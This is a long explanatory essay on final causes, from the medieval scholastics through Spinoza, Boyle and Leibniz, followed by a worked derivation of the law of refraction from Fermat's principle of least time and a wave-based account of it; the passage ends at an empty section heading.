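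Buridan did accept one kind of end. Someone who builds a house does so for his own sake, and he exists before the house does. Buridan called the builder an end "of first intention" and the house an end "of second intention". In this sense the bather is himself the end of his walk, and it is no puzzle that he exists before it. Buridan held that God is the first-intention end of everything.

Åkerlund notices a difficulty here, since a doctor might set out to treat a patient who does not exist. Similarly, a man might go to the hammam to arrange a bath for a friend who, unknown to him, died last night. He goes for the friend's sake, but the friend no longer exists and so cannot be a cause. Åkerlund suggests that the man's conception of his friend might have to be the cause instead, which would make this kind of end depend on thought as well.

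Scholars disagree about how much final causation Buridan's distinction preserves. Åkerlund thinks Buridan accepted a restricted kind for rational agents, while *Buridan's Radical View of Final Causality and Its Influence* stresses that he kept the vocabulary of ends but gave final causes no explanatory role in nature. Either way, Buridan did not regard the bath as a cause of the walk.

Pasnau thinks that Buridan wins the argument with Ockham but that a different opponent might do better. Buridan always assumes that the end is a particular thing, such as Socrates' health next week. But the doctor's end might instead be health in general. Her intention does depend on that, in the sense that she could not try to heal anyone without grasping what health is. Similarly, the bather's end might be bathing in general, which the fire does not destroy. Corcilius's reading of Aristotle, on which an end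 is always a universal, has the same advantage.

Pasnau himself doubts that this is worthwhile, because we would then have to explain what these abstract things are. Another problem is that the bather's walk most obviously depends on his grasp of what bathing is, which is a present state of his mind. Bathing in general also doesn't explain why he turns left towards the hammam rather than right towards the river.

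### Suárez on how an end attracts the will

Francisco Suárez (1548–1617), a Spanish Jesuit, discussed all these earlier arguments at length in his *Metaphysical Disputations* of 1597. He reports that people attributed to both Avicenna and Aquinas the view that an end moves someone through its existence in thought. Pasnau's essay explains that Suárez instead read Aquinas as holding that the end moves someone through its real being, and that Suárez defended this view himself. On this view, knowing about the end is only a necessary condition. A fire has to be near a log to burn it, but the fire's heat burns the log, not its nearness. Similarly, the real bath attracts the man, but only if he thinks of it.

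This seems to conflict with *Francisco Suárez on Causation* (Schmid, 2022), which says that for Suárez an end does not have to exist. Even the holy grail can be a final cause if someone believes in it and thinks it would be good to find. Perhaps "real being" means that the man is attracted to water he could get into rather than to an idea of water, and does not imply that the water exists. If so, Suárez's view was close to Ockham's.

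Suárez defined a cause as something that gives being to something else, so he had a special reason to explain what the bath contributes. He answered that the man's act of wanting the bath comes both from his will, which produces it, and from the bath, which attracts him. The will's producing and the bath's attracting are two descriptions of this one act. Penner (2025), in *Suárez on the Influx or Causality of the Final Cause*, argues that the end's causality is therefore a component of the action itself and simultaneous with efficient causality. The bath would then not act on the man from the future, because it would attract him when he wants it.

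Even so, Vdóvina (2017), in *After Suárez*, argues that Suárez left the main question unanswered. Once the man wants the bath, we can distinguish the two sources of his wanting, but this does not explain how something that doesn't exist could have made him want it. Her objection seems fair, because simultaneity solves the problem about the order of cause and effect but not the one about the burnt bath-house.

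Pedro Hurtado de Mendoza, a younger Jesuit, replied to Suárez in 1617 that a final cause is not a real cause in the strict sense, and that it draws the will by its goodness, without physical influence. He and later scholastics distinguished physical causes, which act through their own existence, from intentional causes, which move someone only as objects of thought. The bath is an intentional cause of the walk, and the man's will is a physical one. The distinction describes the bather's situation accurately, but it comes close to Buridan's view that the bath is not literally a cause.

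### Rain, fire and swallows

Tying ends to minds strongly affected how medieval philosophers thought about the rest of nature. Aristotle had discussed whether rain falls in order to make the corn grow. Pasnau explains that Aristotle's medieval readers thought of ends as particular future things, so they had to ask how this summer's corn, not yet grown, could have anything to do with today's rain. Rain has no mind that could connect the two by intending the corn.

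Aquinas concluded that God intends the ends of natural things. Just as an arrow flies towards a target because an archer aimed it, things without reason, including plants and animals, tend towards ends that God has given them. Aristotle had remarked that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, the wood would turn into a ship by nature. Aquinas took this to mean that nature is a divine art that God has placed in things. Suárez later held that God cooperates in everything natural things do, with their ends in view. This raised a new problem, because he and his predecessors believed that nothing can act on God, and so no end can attract him. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francisco Suárez (1548—1617)*, Suárez answered that ends cause what God does in the world but do not cause anything within God.

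Ockham accepted on faith that God has a purpose for everything in nature, but he did not think reason could prove it. If someone asks why fire heats wood rather than cooling it, we can answer that this is the nature of fire, and someone who relied on reason alone would not go on to ask what the heating is for. Ockham allowed a looser sense of "end", meaning whatever normally follows if nothing interferes, just as if someone had foreseen and wanted it, but he regarded this as an improper use of the word.

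Ockham thought people differ from fire because they can act differently in exactly the same circumstances. The bather might have gone to the market instead, with nothing else changed, because he wanted something there. Ockham extended the point to animals, whose appetites change, but not to plants or stones. His argument depends on a strong view of free will, in which nothing before a choice determines it. Anyone who thinks the man's desires and circumstances determined his walk would need other evidence that he was walking for the sake of a bath.

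Buridan thought that a swallow building a nest knows no more about the chicks to come than a tree knows about its fruit. The chicks depend on the mating, the nest and the eggs, and none of these depends on the chicks. For Buridan, the real explanation of the swallow's behaviour is her own nature, the influence of the heavens at that time of year, and God. He did not mind people saying that she builds the nest for her young, since the young are much easier to observe than her nature.

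## A house and a falling stone: why early modern philosophers rejected final causes

Buridan had denied that ends are literally causes but otherwise mostly kept to Aristotle's framework. In the seventeenth century the same denial became part of a general attack on Aristotle's way of explaining nature. The fiercest critic was Baruch Spinoza (1632–1677), a Dutch philosopher whose *Ethics* appeared shortly after his death. He wrote the book like a geometry textbook, with definitions, axioms and numbered propositions, but his best-known remarks on final causes are in two passages of ordinary prose, one about a falling stone and the other about a house.

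### Why the stone fell

In the appendix to Part I, Spinoza imagines a stone falling from a roof onto a man's head and killing him. Some people, he says, will argue that it fell in order to kill the man, since so many circumstances could hardly have come together by chance. If we answer that the wind was blowing and the man was walking that way, they ask why the wind was blowing just then and why the man was there. If we say that the sea had become rough the day before and that a friend had invited him, they ask why the sea was rough and why the friend had invited him then. They keep asking until we take refuge in the will of God, which Spinoza calls "the sanctuary of ignorance".

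Spinoza contrasts this with proving a claim by showing that its denial is impossible. His opponents show only that we don't know all the causes. Our knowledge of causes always runs out eventually, but it doesn't follow that anyone intended the man's death.

Spinoza's opponents have a point about coincidence. The rough sea helps to explain the wind, and the invitation explains why the man was in the street, but neither explains why the stone and the man reached the same spot at the same time. A murderer on the roof would explain that coincidence. Spinoza could reply that two separate chains of causes are enough to bring the stone and the man together, so there is nothing left for a purpose to explain.

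Spinoza rejects this explanation because he thinks God had no wish for the man to die. His objection does not depend on the death coming after the fall. If God had wanted the man to die, he would have wanted it before the stone fell (or outside time, as many theologians held), so the death would not have had to cause the fall.

He also describes why people find such explanations natural. We are born ignorant of the causes of things but aware that we want what is useful to us. We find that eyes are useful for seeing, teeth for chewing and the sea for feeding fish, and since we know that we did not make these things, we conclude that some ruler of nature made them for us. We then have to explain earthquakes and diseases as punishments, even though they strike good and bad people alike. Oliva (2019), in *Spinoza's critique of final causes*, suggests that the belief turns into superstition at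 this stage, because people keep it even when the kind of everyday experience that first supported it counts against it. Spinoza treats this history as part of his case that nature has no purposes, but it is weak evidence by itself, since people can arrive at a true belief for bad reasons.

### What the house was for

Spinoza discusses a real purpose, that of a house, in the preface to *Ethics Part 4, Of Human Bondage, or the Strength of the Emotions*. He says that when we call being lived in the final cause of a house, we mean only that a man thought of the conveniences of living in a house and therefore wanted to build one. Being lived in, considered as a final cause, is just this desire, "which is really the efficient cause". Shortly afterwards he defines the end for the sake of which we do something as a desire.

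This is the modern causal account of purpose, and it already answers the objection from backward causation. Spinoza explains the house by a desire the man had before he dug the foundations, whether or not he ever moved in.

Buridan had given a similar account of the old woman going to mass. Spinoza also explains why an end seems to be a special kind of cause. People are aware of their desires but usually ignorant of what produced them, so they start their explanations with the desire. The builder knows that he wants a house of his own, but he may not know that he wants one because he spent his childhood in a damp room with four brothers.

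"The stone fell in order to kill him" and "he built the house in order to live in it" have the same form, but only the second describes something caused by a desire. Oliva argues that the preface to Part IV of Spinoza's *Ethics* does not revise the appendix to Part I, since Spinoza allows the house a final cause only by identifying it with an efficient cause, the builder's desire to live there.

Ockham's complaint about the bath in the bather's mind also applies to Spinoza's definition. If the man's end is his desire, he had his end before he started building. To answer the complaint, Spinoza needs to distinguish the desire, which causes the building, from its content, which is what the man wants. But this also suggests that the content matters to what he builds, since he would have built something else if he had wanted somewhere to keep cows.

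### Bacon, Descartes, Hobbes and the mechanical philosophy

Francis Bacon (1561–1626), an English statesman who wanted science to produce useful inventions, objected to final causes on practical grounds. He said that the search for them is barren and, like a virgin dedicated to God, produces nothing. As Oliva explains, Bacon thought that saying leaves protect the fruit or clouds water the earth doesn't explain how leaves or clouds form. Someone who knew how leaves form might be able to grow better ones.

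Bacon also thought that final causes distort natural science, because people who are satisfied with them stop looking for physical causes. In his *New Organon* (1620), he made an exception for the study of human action. He did not think that final causes in nature were false. In *The Advancement of Learning* (1605), he accepted both that eyelashes protect the eyes and that hair tends to grow around moist openings. The two explanations are compatible, and he objected only when the purpose replaced the physical cause. His objection does not depend on whether causes can come after their effects.

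René Descartes (1596–1650) argued from the limits of human knowledge. In the fourth of his *Meditations* (1641), he says his own nature is weak and limited, while God's is immense and incomprehensible. He thinks this alone makes explanations by ends useless in physics, because it would be rash to try to discover God's "impenetrable" ends. Oliva points out that Descartes does not deny that God has ends. His argument also raises no difficulty about time, since God's purpose in making the sun would not be later than the sun.

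The French philosopher Pierre Gassendi objected that the uses of the parts of the body are obvious. Descartes replied that these parts give us reason to admire God as their maker, and so as an efficient cause, but that we cannot learn from them what he made them for. He was less cautious in the sixth *Meditation*, where he seems to make a claim about God's purposes. He says there that sensations such as thirst and pain exist to inform the mind of what is good or bad for the body, and he appeals to God's goodness to explain this arrangement.

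Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) came closest to Spinoza's treatment of the house, and he published his account before Spinoza did. In *De Corpore* (1655) he says that only things with sense and will have final causes, and that even in them a final cause is really an efficient one. *Leviathan* (1651) describes how this efficient cause works. A voluntary movement such as walking begins with a thought of where to go and how to get there. For Hobbes this thought is itself a motion inside the body. It causes small motions towards the thing the person is thinking of, which he calls appetite, and the last appetite before the person acts is the will.

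Hobbes's reduction does concern time, because it replaces a later end with an earlier motion. He also held that only a moving body in contact with another can set it in motion. This rules out future causes as well as distant ones, since a bath that someone has not yet taken cannot touch him and set him walking. But Hobbes reached this rule while trying to explain everything, including thought, in terms of bodies in motion, rather than by thinking about purposes.

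Many early modern philosophers adopted some form of the "mechanical philosophy", which explained natural change by the size, shape and motion of pieces of matter that push one another. Aristotelians had said that a stone falls because it tends towards its natural place, whereas Descartes said that fast-moving matter circling the earth forces it down. His theory was wrong, but it showed what an explanation of falling that didn't mention an end could look like.

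Mechanism therefore made final causes look unnecessary. If earlier motions completely explain a stone's fall, its end adds nothing to the explanation, whether the end is supposed to act from the future or at the same moment. This argument depends on the mechanical explanation being complete. That was a reasonable hope for falling stones, but nobody in the seventeenth century could explain mechanically how a chick develops in an egg.

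### Turning nature upside down

Spinoza comes closest to the objection from backward causation when he complains that belief in final causes turns nature upside down. He says it treats causes as effects and effects as causes, and puts last what is "by nature" first. Viljanen (2010), in *Causal Efficacy of Representational Content in Spinoza*, quotes the influential modern interpreter Jonathan Bennett, who takes Spinoza to mean that we can't explain an event by a later one, because we can't explain a thing by something it causes.

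Bennett's explanation is partly about time and partly about which thing depends on which. Spinoza's phrase "by nature" fits the idea of dependence better. Someone's eyes and her seeing can exist at the same moment, but the seeing depends on the eyes, so explaining the eyes by the seeing would still reverse the order of dependence. Spinoza's complaint would therefore apply even to an end that existed at the same time as what it was supposed to explain.

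Spinoza thinks the reversal is self-evident and hardly argues for it. He argues at more length that God does not act for a purpose. A God who made the world in order to get something would lack that thing and so would not be perfect. Spinoza also says that what God produces directly is more perfect than what he produces through many steps. If the things he produces directly existed for the sake of the later ones, the later ones would have to be better.

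Lin (2006), in *Teleology and Human Action in Spinoza*, tries to make sense of this second argument. We need a way to tell a goal from a by-product. Someone who plays tennis for its own sake may also become healthier, but health is then a by-product, not the goal. Lin suggests that, for Spinoza, a result that is worse than what produced it must be a by-product. On this principle, God cannot have made the laws of nature in order to have people to worship him, because people are less perfect than those laws. The principle looks false for human beings, because they sometimes work hard for poor results.

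Spinoza's appeal to necessity is harder to follow. He says that nature has no ends because everything follows necessarily from God's nature. But the builder's desire for a house may have been inevitable too, and he would still have built the house to live in it. Lin answers that Spinoza was attacking a specific picture of creation, in which God surveys the possible worlds in his mind and chooses one to create. Spinoza thought that God's idea of a thing and the thing itself are the same thing considered in two ways, so the idea could not have served as a model for making it. This argument does not apply to the builder, because his idea of the house is distinct from the house.

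Carvalho (2020), in *The Issue Of Teleology In Spinoza*, thinks that necessity is the more serious problem for final causes. On his reading, Spinoza assumes that an agent acts for an end only if it can choose freely and has more than one possible option. Spinoza denies that anyone, human or divine, meets these conditions. If Carvalho is right, Spinoza's view implies that the builder has no end either. But then Spinoza's conditions are too strict, because people ordinarily say that a man built a house to live in without first settling whether he could have done otherwise.

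### Does it matter what a desire is about?

Scholars agree that Spinoza denied purposes to God. They disagree about whether he could allow them to the builder.

Spinoza often writes as if people do act for ends. He says that people wrongly suppose natural things act for an end "as men do", and he seems to accept the part about men. Several propositions in Part III of the *Ethics* also describe people as pursuing goals. In one, he says that we strive to bring about whatever we imagine will lead to joy. Lin regards this as strong evidence, though he notes that one could read "as men do" as part of the mistake Spinoza was exposing.

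Bennett accepted that Spinoza made these claims, but argued in *A Study of Spinoza's Ethics* (1984) that he was not entitled to them. In Bennett's example, a man sees a stone coming and raises his hand to deflect it. The natural explanation is that he raised it because he thought this would deflect the stone. The deflection comes after he raises his hand, but the thought comes before, and Bennett asks why Spinoza should object to that explanation.

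His answer depends on a distinction between the features of a cause that make a difference to its effect and those that do not. In Viljanen's example, Bill shoots and kills Fred with a loud gun, but the loudness of the shot plays no part in killing him. Bennett asks whether what a thought is about matters to its effects or is like the loudness of the shot. Viljanen reconstructs the argument roughly as follows.

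1. The causal powers of bodies depend only on mechanical properties, such as size, shape and motion.
2. Mechanical properties do not represent anything.
3. So what a bodily state represents makes no difference to its effects.
4. For Spinoza, the causal order of thoughts matches the causal order of bodies.
5. So what a thought represents makes no difference to its effects either.

Bennett's comparison with a page covered in ink makes the second and third steps easier to see. The page's effects depend on its size, shape and chemistry, not on whether it is a map of Sussex. The fourth step is Spinoza's doctrine that each thought is the same thing as some bodily state, considered in a different way. Strictly speaking, Spinoza thinks that no thought moves a body. The man's hand goes up because of the bodily counterpart of his thought, presumably a brain state.

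If the argument works, the consequences are odd. Viljanen imagines feeling thirsty in front of a glass of water and a bowl of salt. He would drink the water because of a feeling and an idea, but not because the feeling was thirst or the idea was of water.

The argument also shows that a present goal representation must cause behaviour because of what it represents, so solving the problem of time is not enough. Bennett's man has a thought before he raises his hand, just as the builder has a desire before he builds. But if it makes no difference that the builder's desire is to live in a house, "he built it in order to live in it" explains why he built it no better than the loudness of the shot explains why Fred died.

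Edwin Curley objected that Bennett's reading has little textual evidence and fits badly with Spinoza's psychology. Viljanen agrees about the evidence. The poor fit is less damaging, because Bennett expected Spinoza to be inconsistent. Bennett suggested that Spinoza might have written the appendix before he had the full case against purposes, or might have grasped that case only at times.

Other critics tried to fit content into Spinoza's physics. Bennett had added that what a thought represents depends on its relations to other things, including its history, whereas a body has its mechanical properties by itself. Don Garrett, a Spinoza scholar, suggested that a thought might represent some things just by resembling them. Lin replied that resemblance is a relation too. Richard Manning pointed out that when an outside object affects a body, the body's resulting state reflects what is distinctive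 about the object, much as a footprint reflects the shape of a shoe. The state's own properties would then carry its content. According to Viljanen, Bennett could answer that the effects are still caused entirely by the motions of the particles and not by the content they carry.

Manning's suggestion seems better than this answer allows. Suppose a driver follows the map to Lewes. The page affects her eyes only through the shapes of its marks, but the marks have those shapes because a surveyor copied the roads of Sussex. So although being a map of Sussex exerts no force, it helps to explain why following the marks takes her to Lewes. It is less clear whether this is enough to make content a cause. Lin instead denies that, for Spinoza, an idea's powers depend only on properties it has by itself. Viljanen considers this the most effective reply to Bennett so far.

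Harrop (2022), in *Spinoza, Explained*, argues that Spinoza would exclude teleological explanations from a mature science, even a science of human beings. The argument relies on two of Spinoza's other doctrines, that each thing strives to stay in existence and that we are active only when what we do follows from our own essence. Harrop argues that these doctrines conflict with two leading readings on which Spinoza keeps purposes. He concludes that, for Spinoza, the more we see ourselves as governed by ends, the less able we are to reach the highest human happiness.

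The example of the house fits better with the view that Spinoza kept human purposes, because he explains what we mean when we say that the house is for living in and does not say that we are mistaken. But he gave up Aristotle's idea that the value of a goal explains what we do to reach it, as health explained the walk after dinner by making it worth taking. McDonough (2011), in *The Heyday of Teleology and Early Modern Philosophy*, emphasises Spinoza's claim that we judge things good because we want them, and not the other way round. A miser, for example, thinks money the best thing there is because he desires it. Similarly, for Spinoza, the builder's desire explains the house, and the value of living there explains neither the desire nor the house.

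### Boyle and Leibniz in defence of ends

Most of Spinoza's contemporaries rejected much less than he did. McDonough argues that mainstream mechanists kept using many kinds of teleological explanation but changed what they meant by them. Robert Boyle (1627–1691), a chemist and leading advocate of the mechanical philosophy, defended such explanations in *A Disquisition about the Final Causes of Natural Things* (1688).

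Like Aquinas with his archer and arrow, Boyle held that a thing without a mind can act for an end that an intelligent agent has given it. He thought God could have arranged matter so that each part of the world worked towards his ends as reliably as if it understood them. Purpose and mechanism do not compete on this view, because God's purposes explain the design and pieces of matter carry it out by pushing one another. Since the designer's intention does not come after the world, Boyle's view is no more open to the objection from backward causation than Spinoza's explanation of the house. Spinoza would object instead that there was no such designer.

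Against Descartes, Boyle argued that we can know some of God's ends without claiming to know them all. He imagined a countryman who finds an elaborate astronomical instrument in a mathematician's garden. The man would be presumptuous to think he could discover everything the instrument was for. But if he sees a shadow moving across its hour lines, he can safely conclude that one of its purposes is to tell the time. This seems a good reply to Descartes, who granted that the world has a maker, but it would not persuade anyone who doubted that.

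Boyle also had an answer to the charge that final causes are barren. He reported asking William Harvey what had made him think that the blood circulates. Harvey said he had noticed that the valves in the veins let blood flow towards the heart but not away from it, and he did not believe that nature would have placed so many valves there without a design. He therefore supposed that blood went out through the arteries and came back through the veins. So asking what the valves were for led Harvey to the idea of circulation, although he still needed experiments to establish it. Bacon's supporters could reply that the real clue was that the valves open only one way, which is a mechanical fact.

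McDonough thinks that mechanists like Boyle did demote final causes in one respect. In their view, a stone has its own power to break a window, but it has an end only because God gave it one. Many of them also believed, as Ockham had, in a strong kind of free will. McDonough gives the example of ordering chocolate ice cream when chocolate is his favourite and the only alternative is pistachio, which he detests. On this view, even these reasons do not completely explain his choice. The ultimate explanation is an act of will, which is an efficient cause.

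Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), the German philosopher and mathematician, wanted to restore final causes to equal standing with efficient causes. He said that we can explain everything in nature both by efficient causes, in what he called the kingdom of power, and by final causes, in the kingdom of wisdom. He held that the two kingdoms are always in harmony, and that a final cause never interrupts the motions of bodies or fills a gap between them.

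In his *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), Leibniz compares explaining nature with writing history. A prince captures a fortress, and a historian explains that a spark released the particles of gunpowder, which drove a hard, heavy body against the walls. The explanation might be entirely correct, but it leaves out why the prince chose that time and those means. Leibniz thought physicists who mention only particles leave out the same kind of reason when they explain the world.

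The comparison works for the prince, who certainly had a plan. To extend it to the world, Leibniz argued that the laws of motion do not follow from logic or from the nature of matter alone. He concluded that they could have been different, so something must explain why these laws hold and not others. He thought God chose them because they were the best. Spinoza would deny that the laws could have been different, and someone else might accept that they could have been but see no need for further explanation.

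Leibniz treated human purposes in a similar way. When the man raises his hand against the stone, his desire leads to the next state of his soul, and the motions in his body lead to the movement of his arm. The soul and body do not act on each other, because God arranged from the beginning that they would always agree. The desire exists before the hand goes up, so this theory does not require backward causation either.

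Leibniz also claimed that reasoning from ends could lead to discoveries in physics, and his favourite example was the path of a ray of light. He needed this claim because adding God's reasons to results that physicists had already reached without final causes could not show that such causes deserved equal standing.

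## A ray of light: a law that mentions the end point

Leibniz took his favourite example from Pierre de Fermat, a French magistrate and mathematician. In 1662 Fermat started from the principle that light travelling between two points takes the path of least time, and derived the law of refraction, which describes how light bends when it passes from air into water. The principle mentions the point where the light ends up, so the light's destination seems to explain where it enters the water, much as "to catch the train" explains why the woman left early.

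### Deriving the law of refraction

Suppose a lamp hangs above a pool and a small target lies under the water. Light travels more slowly in water than in air. The quickest path within either one is a straight line, so to find the quickest path from the lamp to the target, we only need to find where it crosses the surface.

Let the lamp be at height a, the target at depth b, and the horizontal distance between them d. The light crosses the surface at a distance x from the point directly below the lamp. Its speed is v₁ in air and v₂ in water.

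1. By Pythagoras' theorem, the light travels √(a² + x²) in air and √(b² + (d − x)²) in water.
2. Dividing each distance by the speed gives the total time, T = √(a² + x²)/v₁ + √(b² + (d − x)²)/v₂.
3. At the quickest crossing, a tiny shift in x makes almost no difference to T, just as the ground is level at the bottom of a valley. So the rate at which T changes with x is zero, which gives x/(v₁√(a² + x²)) = (d − x)/(v₂√(b² + (d − x)²)).
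4. The fraction x/√(a² + x²) is the sine of the angle i between the ray in air and a line perpendicular to the surface. Similarly, (d − x)/√(b² + (d − x)²) is the sine of the angle r between the ray in water and that line. So sin i/v₁ = sin r/v₂.

The last equation is the law of refraction, usually written as sin i = n sin r. The refractive index n is the speed of light in air divided by its speed in water, and is about 4/3.

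Now suppose the lamp is 1 m above the surface, and the target is 1 m below the surface and 1 m to the side of the lamp. We can compare travel times using each path's optical length, which is the distance in air plus 4/3 of the distance in water. This is how far the light would travel in air in the same time.

| Crossing point | Distance in air | Distance in water | Optical length |
|---|---|---|---|
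| 0.50 m (straight line) | 1.118 m | 1.118 m | 2.609 m |
| 0.59 m (quickest) | 1.161 m | 1.081 m | 2.602 m |
| 0.70 m | 1.221 m | 1.044 m | 2.613 m |
| 1.00 m | 1.414 m | 1.000 m | 2.748 m |

The quickest path is slightly longer than the straight line, but less of it is in water. The ray meets the surface at about 30.5 degrees from the perpendicular and continues at about 22.4 degrees. The sines of these angles are 0.507 and 0.380, and their ratio is 4/3, as the law requires.

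The University of Virginia's *Fermat's Principle of Least Time* repeats the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison of light to a lifeguard who sees a swimmer in trouble some way along the beach. The lifeguard runs faster than she swims, so she should run further along the sand before entering the water. The geometry is the same for light, but the lifeguard chooses her route because she wants to reach the swimmer.

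### Clerselier's objection and Fermat's reply

Descartes published the law of refraction in 1637. He derived it by comparing light to a ball driven through a thin cloth and assuming that light passes more easily through water than through air. Alvarez Jiménez, Jullien and Martínez-Adame (2015), in *On the analytic and synthetic demonstrations in Fermat's work*, describe how Fermat rejected this proof from the start. In 1658 he still claimed that nobody knew the true ratio, although measurements agreed with Descartes.

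Fermat wrote in a 1664 letter to an unnamed correspondent, *Fermat a M. de ...*, that he had hoped his principle would give a ratio close but not identical to Descartes's. When he got exactly Descartes's ratio, he thought he had made a mistake and repeated the calculation several times. He concluded that Descartes's law was true but that Descartes's proof of it was full of errors.

Claude Clerselier, who had published Descartes's letters, replied on behalf of the Cartesians in a letter of 6 May 1662, *Clerselier a Fermat*. He praised Fermat's geometry but said the principle was "moral" and not physical. He seems to have meant that it could guide someone who makes choices but could not make anything happen in nature. Nature could follow such a principle only if it had knowledge, but it acts without foresight or choice.

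Clerselier's best argument concerns the moment when the light reaches the surface. From there, it could get to any point on a circle around the crossing point in the same time, so saving time does not favour one of these points over another. To head for the target, the light would have to remember where it had started and that it had orders to find the quickest way from there to the target. Clerselier also pointed out that a ball shot at a slant into water turns away from the perpendicular, although turning towards it would be quicker. He asked why light should take the quickest path if balls do not.

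Clerselier complained that nothing at the surface could indicate where the light had come from or where it was going. This is not quite the objection from backward causation, because it also applies to the starting point, which lies in the past but is just as absent from the surface as the target.

Fermat replied on 21 May, with some irony, that he had never claimed to know nature's secrets. He said he had only offered her a little help with geometry, and if she could manage without it, he would be content to keep his geometrical problem. He was retreating from an earlier letter to the physician Marin Cureau de la Chambre, in the collected *Œuvres de Fermat*, where he had proposed to find the reason for refraction in the principle that nature always acts by the shortest and easiest ways. But the more modest position is a good answer to Clerselier, because a principle can correctly pick out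 the path light takes without identifying what makes the light take it.

### Leibniz and the most determined path

According to *The Easiest and the Most Determined* (Silvestri, 2017), Leibniz claimed from 1678 at the latest that final causes help us find the laws of nature. But light does not always take the quickest path, so he first had to revise Fermat's principle.

Imagine a mirror bent into a circle of radius 1 m, with its reflecting side facing inwards. A lamp stands half a metre to the left of the centre, and an observer's eye is half a metre to the right. One ray reaches the eye after reflecting off a point on the mirror equally far from the lamp and the eye, travelling 2.236 m in total. Moving the point of reflection slightly in either direction round the circle shortens the path. A path via the point on the mirror nearest the eye would be only 2 m long. So this ray takes the longest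 possible path with one reflection.

Fermat knew about such cases and answered that whatever rests on a point of a curve also rests on the straight line that touches the curve there. If we replace the curved mirror with a flat one at the point of reflection, the ray's path is the shortest after all. In *Leibniz on Natural Teleology and the Laws of Optics*, McDonough (2009) says that Cartesians could see this only as an ad hoc repair. The flat mirror can stand in for the curved one because only the small piece of mirror that the ray hits affects the direction in which it reflects.

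Leibniz proposed instead that light takes the "most determined" path. He measured the "ease" of a path by multiplying the distance in each medium by that medium's resistance, and he required the actual path's ease to be unique among neighbouring paths. In modern terms, the time has to be stationary, so a slight change in the path makes almost no difference to it. This is true at a maximum as well as a minimum, so the principle covers the circular mirror. His new calculus also made the derivation much easier, because he could use the method in step 3 above.

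The revised principle is better physics, but it makes light look less purposeful. Someone who always takes the quickest route appears to want to save time, but one who sometimes takes the slowest does not appear to want anything in particular. Leibniz could say that God values order rather than speed, but that would be God's purpose rather than the light's.

This is close to how he answered the objection that a ray has no knowledge. He said that a law of nature determines the path, not any decision by the ray, and that a law about whole paths requires no more thought in the ray than the laws of collision require in a billiard ball. If the arrangement needed foresight, he said, God had it. His answer meets Clerselier's charge that the principle puts knowledge into nature, but it also removes one of the main reasons for thinking that the ray has a goal.

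McDonough thinks the explanation is still teleological, in a thin sense that requires neither a mind nor anything good for the ray. His first reason is that the explanation appeals to an outcome, since the ray passes through a certain point in order to reach its end point by the easiest path. His second is that in different circumstances the ray would have behaved differently but still taken the easiest path. He compares the ray to a bear that swats at a beehive to get honey and would have gone round a barrier if there had been one.

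Leibniz's claim about discovery is easier to defend. Fermat assumed, contrary to Descartes, that light is slower in water than in air, and mid-nineteenth-century experiments proved Fermat right. Leibniz had sided with Descartes about the speed. Jonathan Bennett complained that Leibniz used this one example every time he said that final causes were useful in physics. McDonough replies that Leibniz applied the same methods to other problems, such as the shape of a hanging chain, which settles so that its weight is as low as possible. But explaining the shape of a chain that is already hanging still involves no later event, so a problem about a maximum or minimum need not be about the future. Looking for what nature minimises can be a good way to find laws whether or not nature has purposes.

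### Why the target does not act on the light

The law of refraction, sin i = n sin r, contains no term for the target. We started with the lamp's height, the target's depth and the distance between them, but none of these appears in the law. It relates the ray's direction just above the surface to its direction just below it, and the only other quantity in it is n, the ratio of the two speeds.

We can also derive the law without choosing an end point. Christiaan Huygens, a Dutch physicist who knew Leibniz, explained refraction by treating light as a wave. A beam has a front at right angles to its direction, and when the beam meets the water at a slant, one end of the front enters first and slows down. While the other end travels v₁t through the air to reach the surface, the first end travels only v₂t through the water, so the front swings round. Each distance is one side of a right-angled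 triangle, and the two triangles share the same stretch of surface, s, as their longest side. So sin i = v₁t/s and sin r = v₂t/s, and dividing one by the other gives the law of refraction.

Clerselier was therefore right that something at the surface must turn the light, but wrong about what it was. The direction in which the light arrives and its change in speed are enough to determine the turn, without further reference to the lamp or the target.

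Leibniz noticed a feature of such problems that helps to explain why the two descriptions agree. In a curve of quickest descent, he said, the best path is found in every part as well as in the whole. The same is true of the ray in the pool, because a quicker way between any two points on its path would make the whole journey quicker too. This holds even for two points on either side of the surface and as close to it as we like, so we can work out how the ray bends there without referring to the distant target.

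The target is in the calculation because whoever posed the problem put it there. We could instead have asked where a narrow beam goes if it leaves the lamp at 30.5 degrees. The law of refraction gives its new direction, from which we can work out that it is 1 m to the side at a depth of 1 m. Fermat's principle lets us start from that position and work out where the beam crossed the surface. Similarly, a detective might use a bullet hole in a wall to work out which window the bullet came through, without supposing that the hole drew the bullet towards it.

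Now suppose we drain the pool and leave the beam pointing in the same direction. The beam goes straight and passes about 18 cm to one side of the target. It has still taken the quickest path to the place where it arrived, so it hasn't failed. But if the lifeguard found that the tide had gone out, she would run straight to the swimmer, because she would still want to reach him.

This is a problem for McDonough's comparison with the bear. The bear finds another way to the same honey when we put up a barrier, but the beam misses its target when we drain the pool. A lamp that shines in all directions will still light up the target, but with light that would have gone elsewhere if the water had been there.

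McDonough himself denies that we explain a billiard ball's motion by its purpose when we work out its earlier position from a later one, since the ball would not have adjusted its behaviour to get there. The beam would not have adjusted either. He is right that something can have a purpose without being able to fail, since a missile that never missed would still have a target. But the missile would change course if its target moved, whereas moving the target in the pool does not change the beam's course.

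### How waves pick out the path

The wave nature of light explains why it takes a path whose travel time is stationary, and why that time need not be a minimum.

Light from a lamp spreads in all directions, and we can think of waves as reaching the target by every possible route. Two waves reinforce each other if their crests arrive together, and cancel if the crests of one arrive with the troughs of the other. So the target receives most of its light from groups of neighbouring routes that take almost the same time.

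In the pool, these are the routes that cross the surface near 0.59 m. Green light has a wavelength of about half a thousandth of a millimetre. Moving the crossing point by half a millimetre there delays the wave by less than half a wavelength, so the waves that cross within this narrow strip arrive more or less in step. At 0.50 m, where the straight line crosses, moving the crossing point by less than two thousandths of a millimetre turns a crest into a trough, so neighbouring waves almost completely cancel each other.

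The same thing happens at the circular mirror, because the time also changes very little near the longest path. vCalc's *The principle of least time* describes Fermat's principle as really one of least or greatest time. That is slightly too narrow, because, as MathPages' *Paths Not Taken* notes, a stationary path may take neither the least nor the greatest time.

Nothing in this explanation runs backwards in time. The waves leave the lamp, travel by different routes and combine when they arrive. The light does not compare the routes before leaving the lamp, and its arrival does not affect waves still on their way.

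### Which description is more basic?

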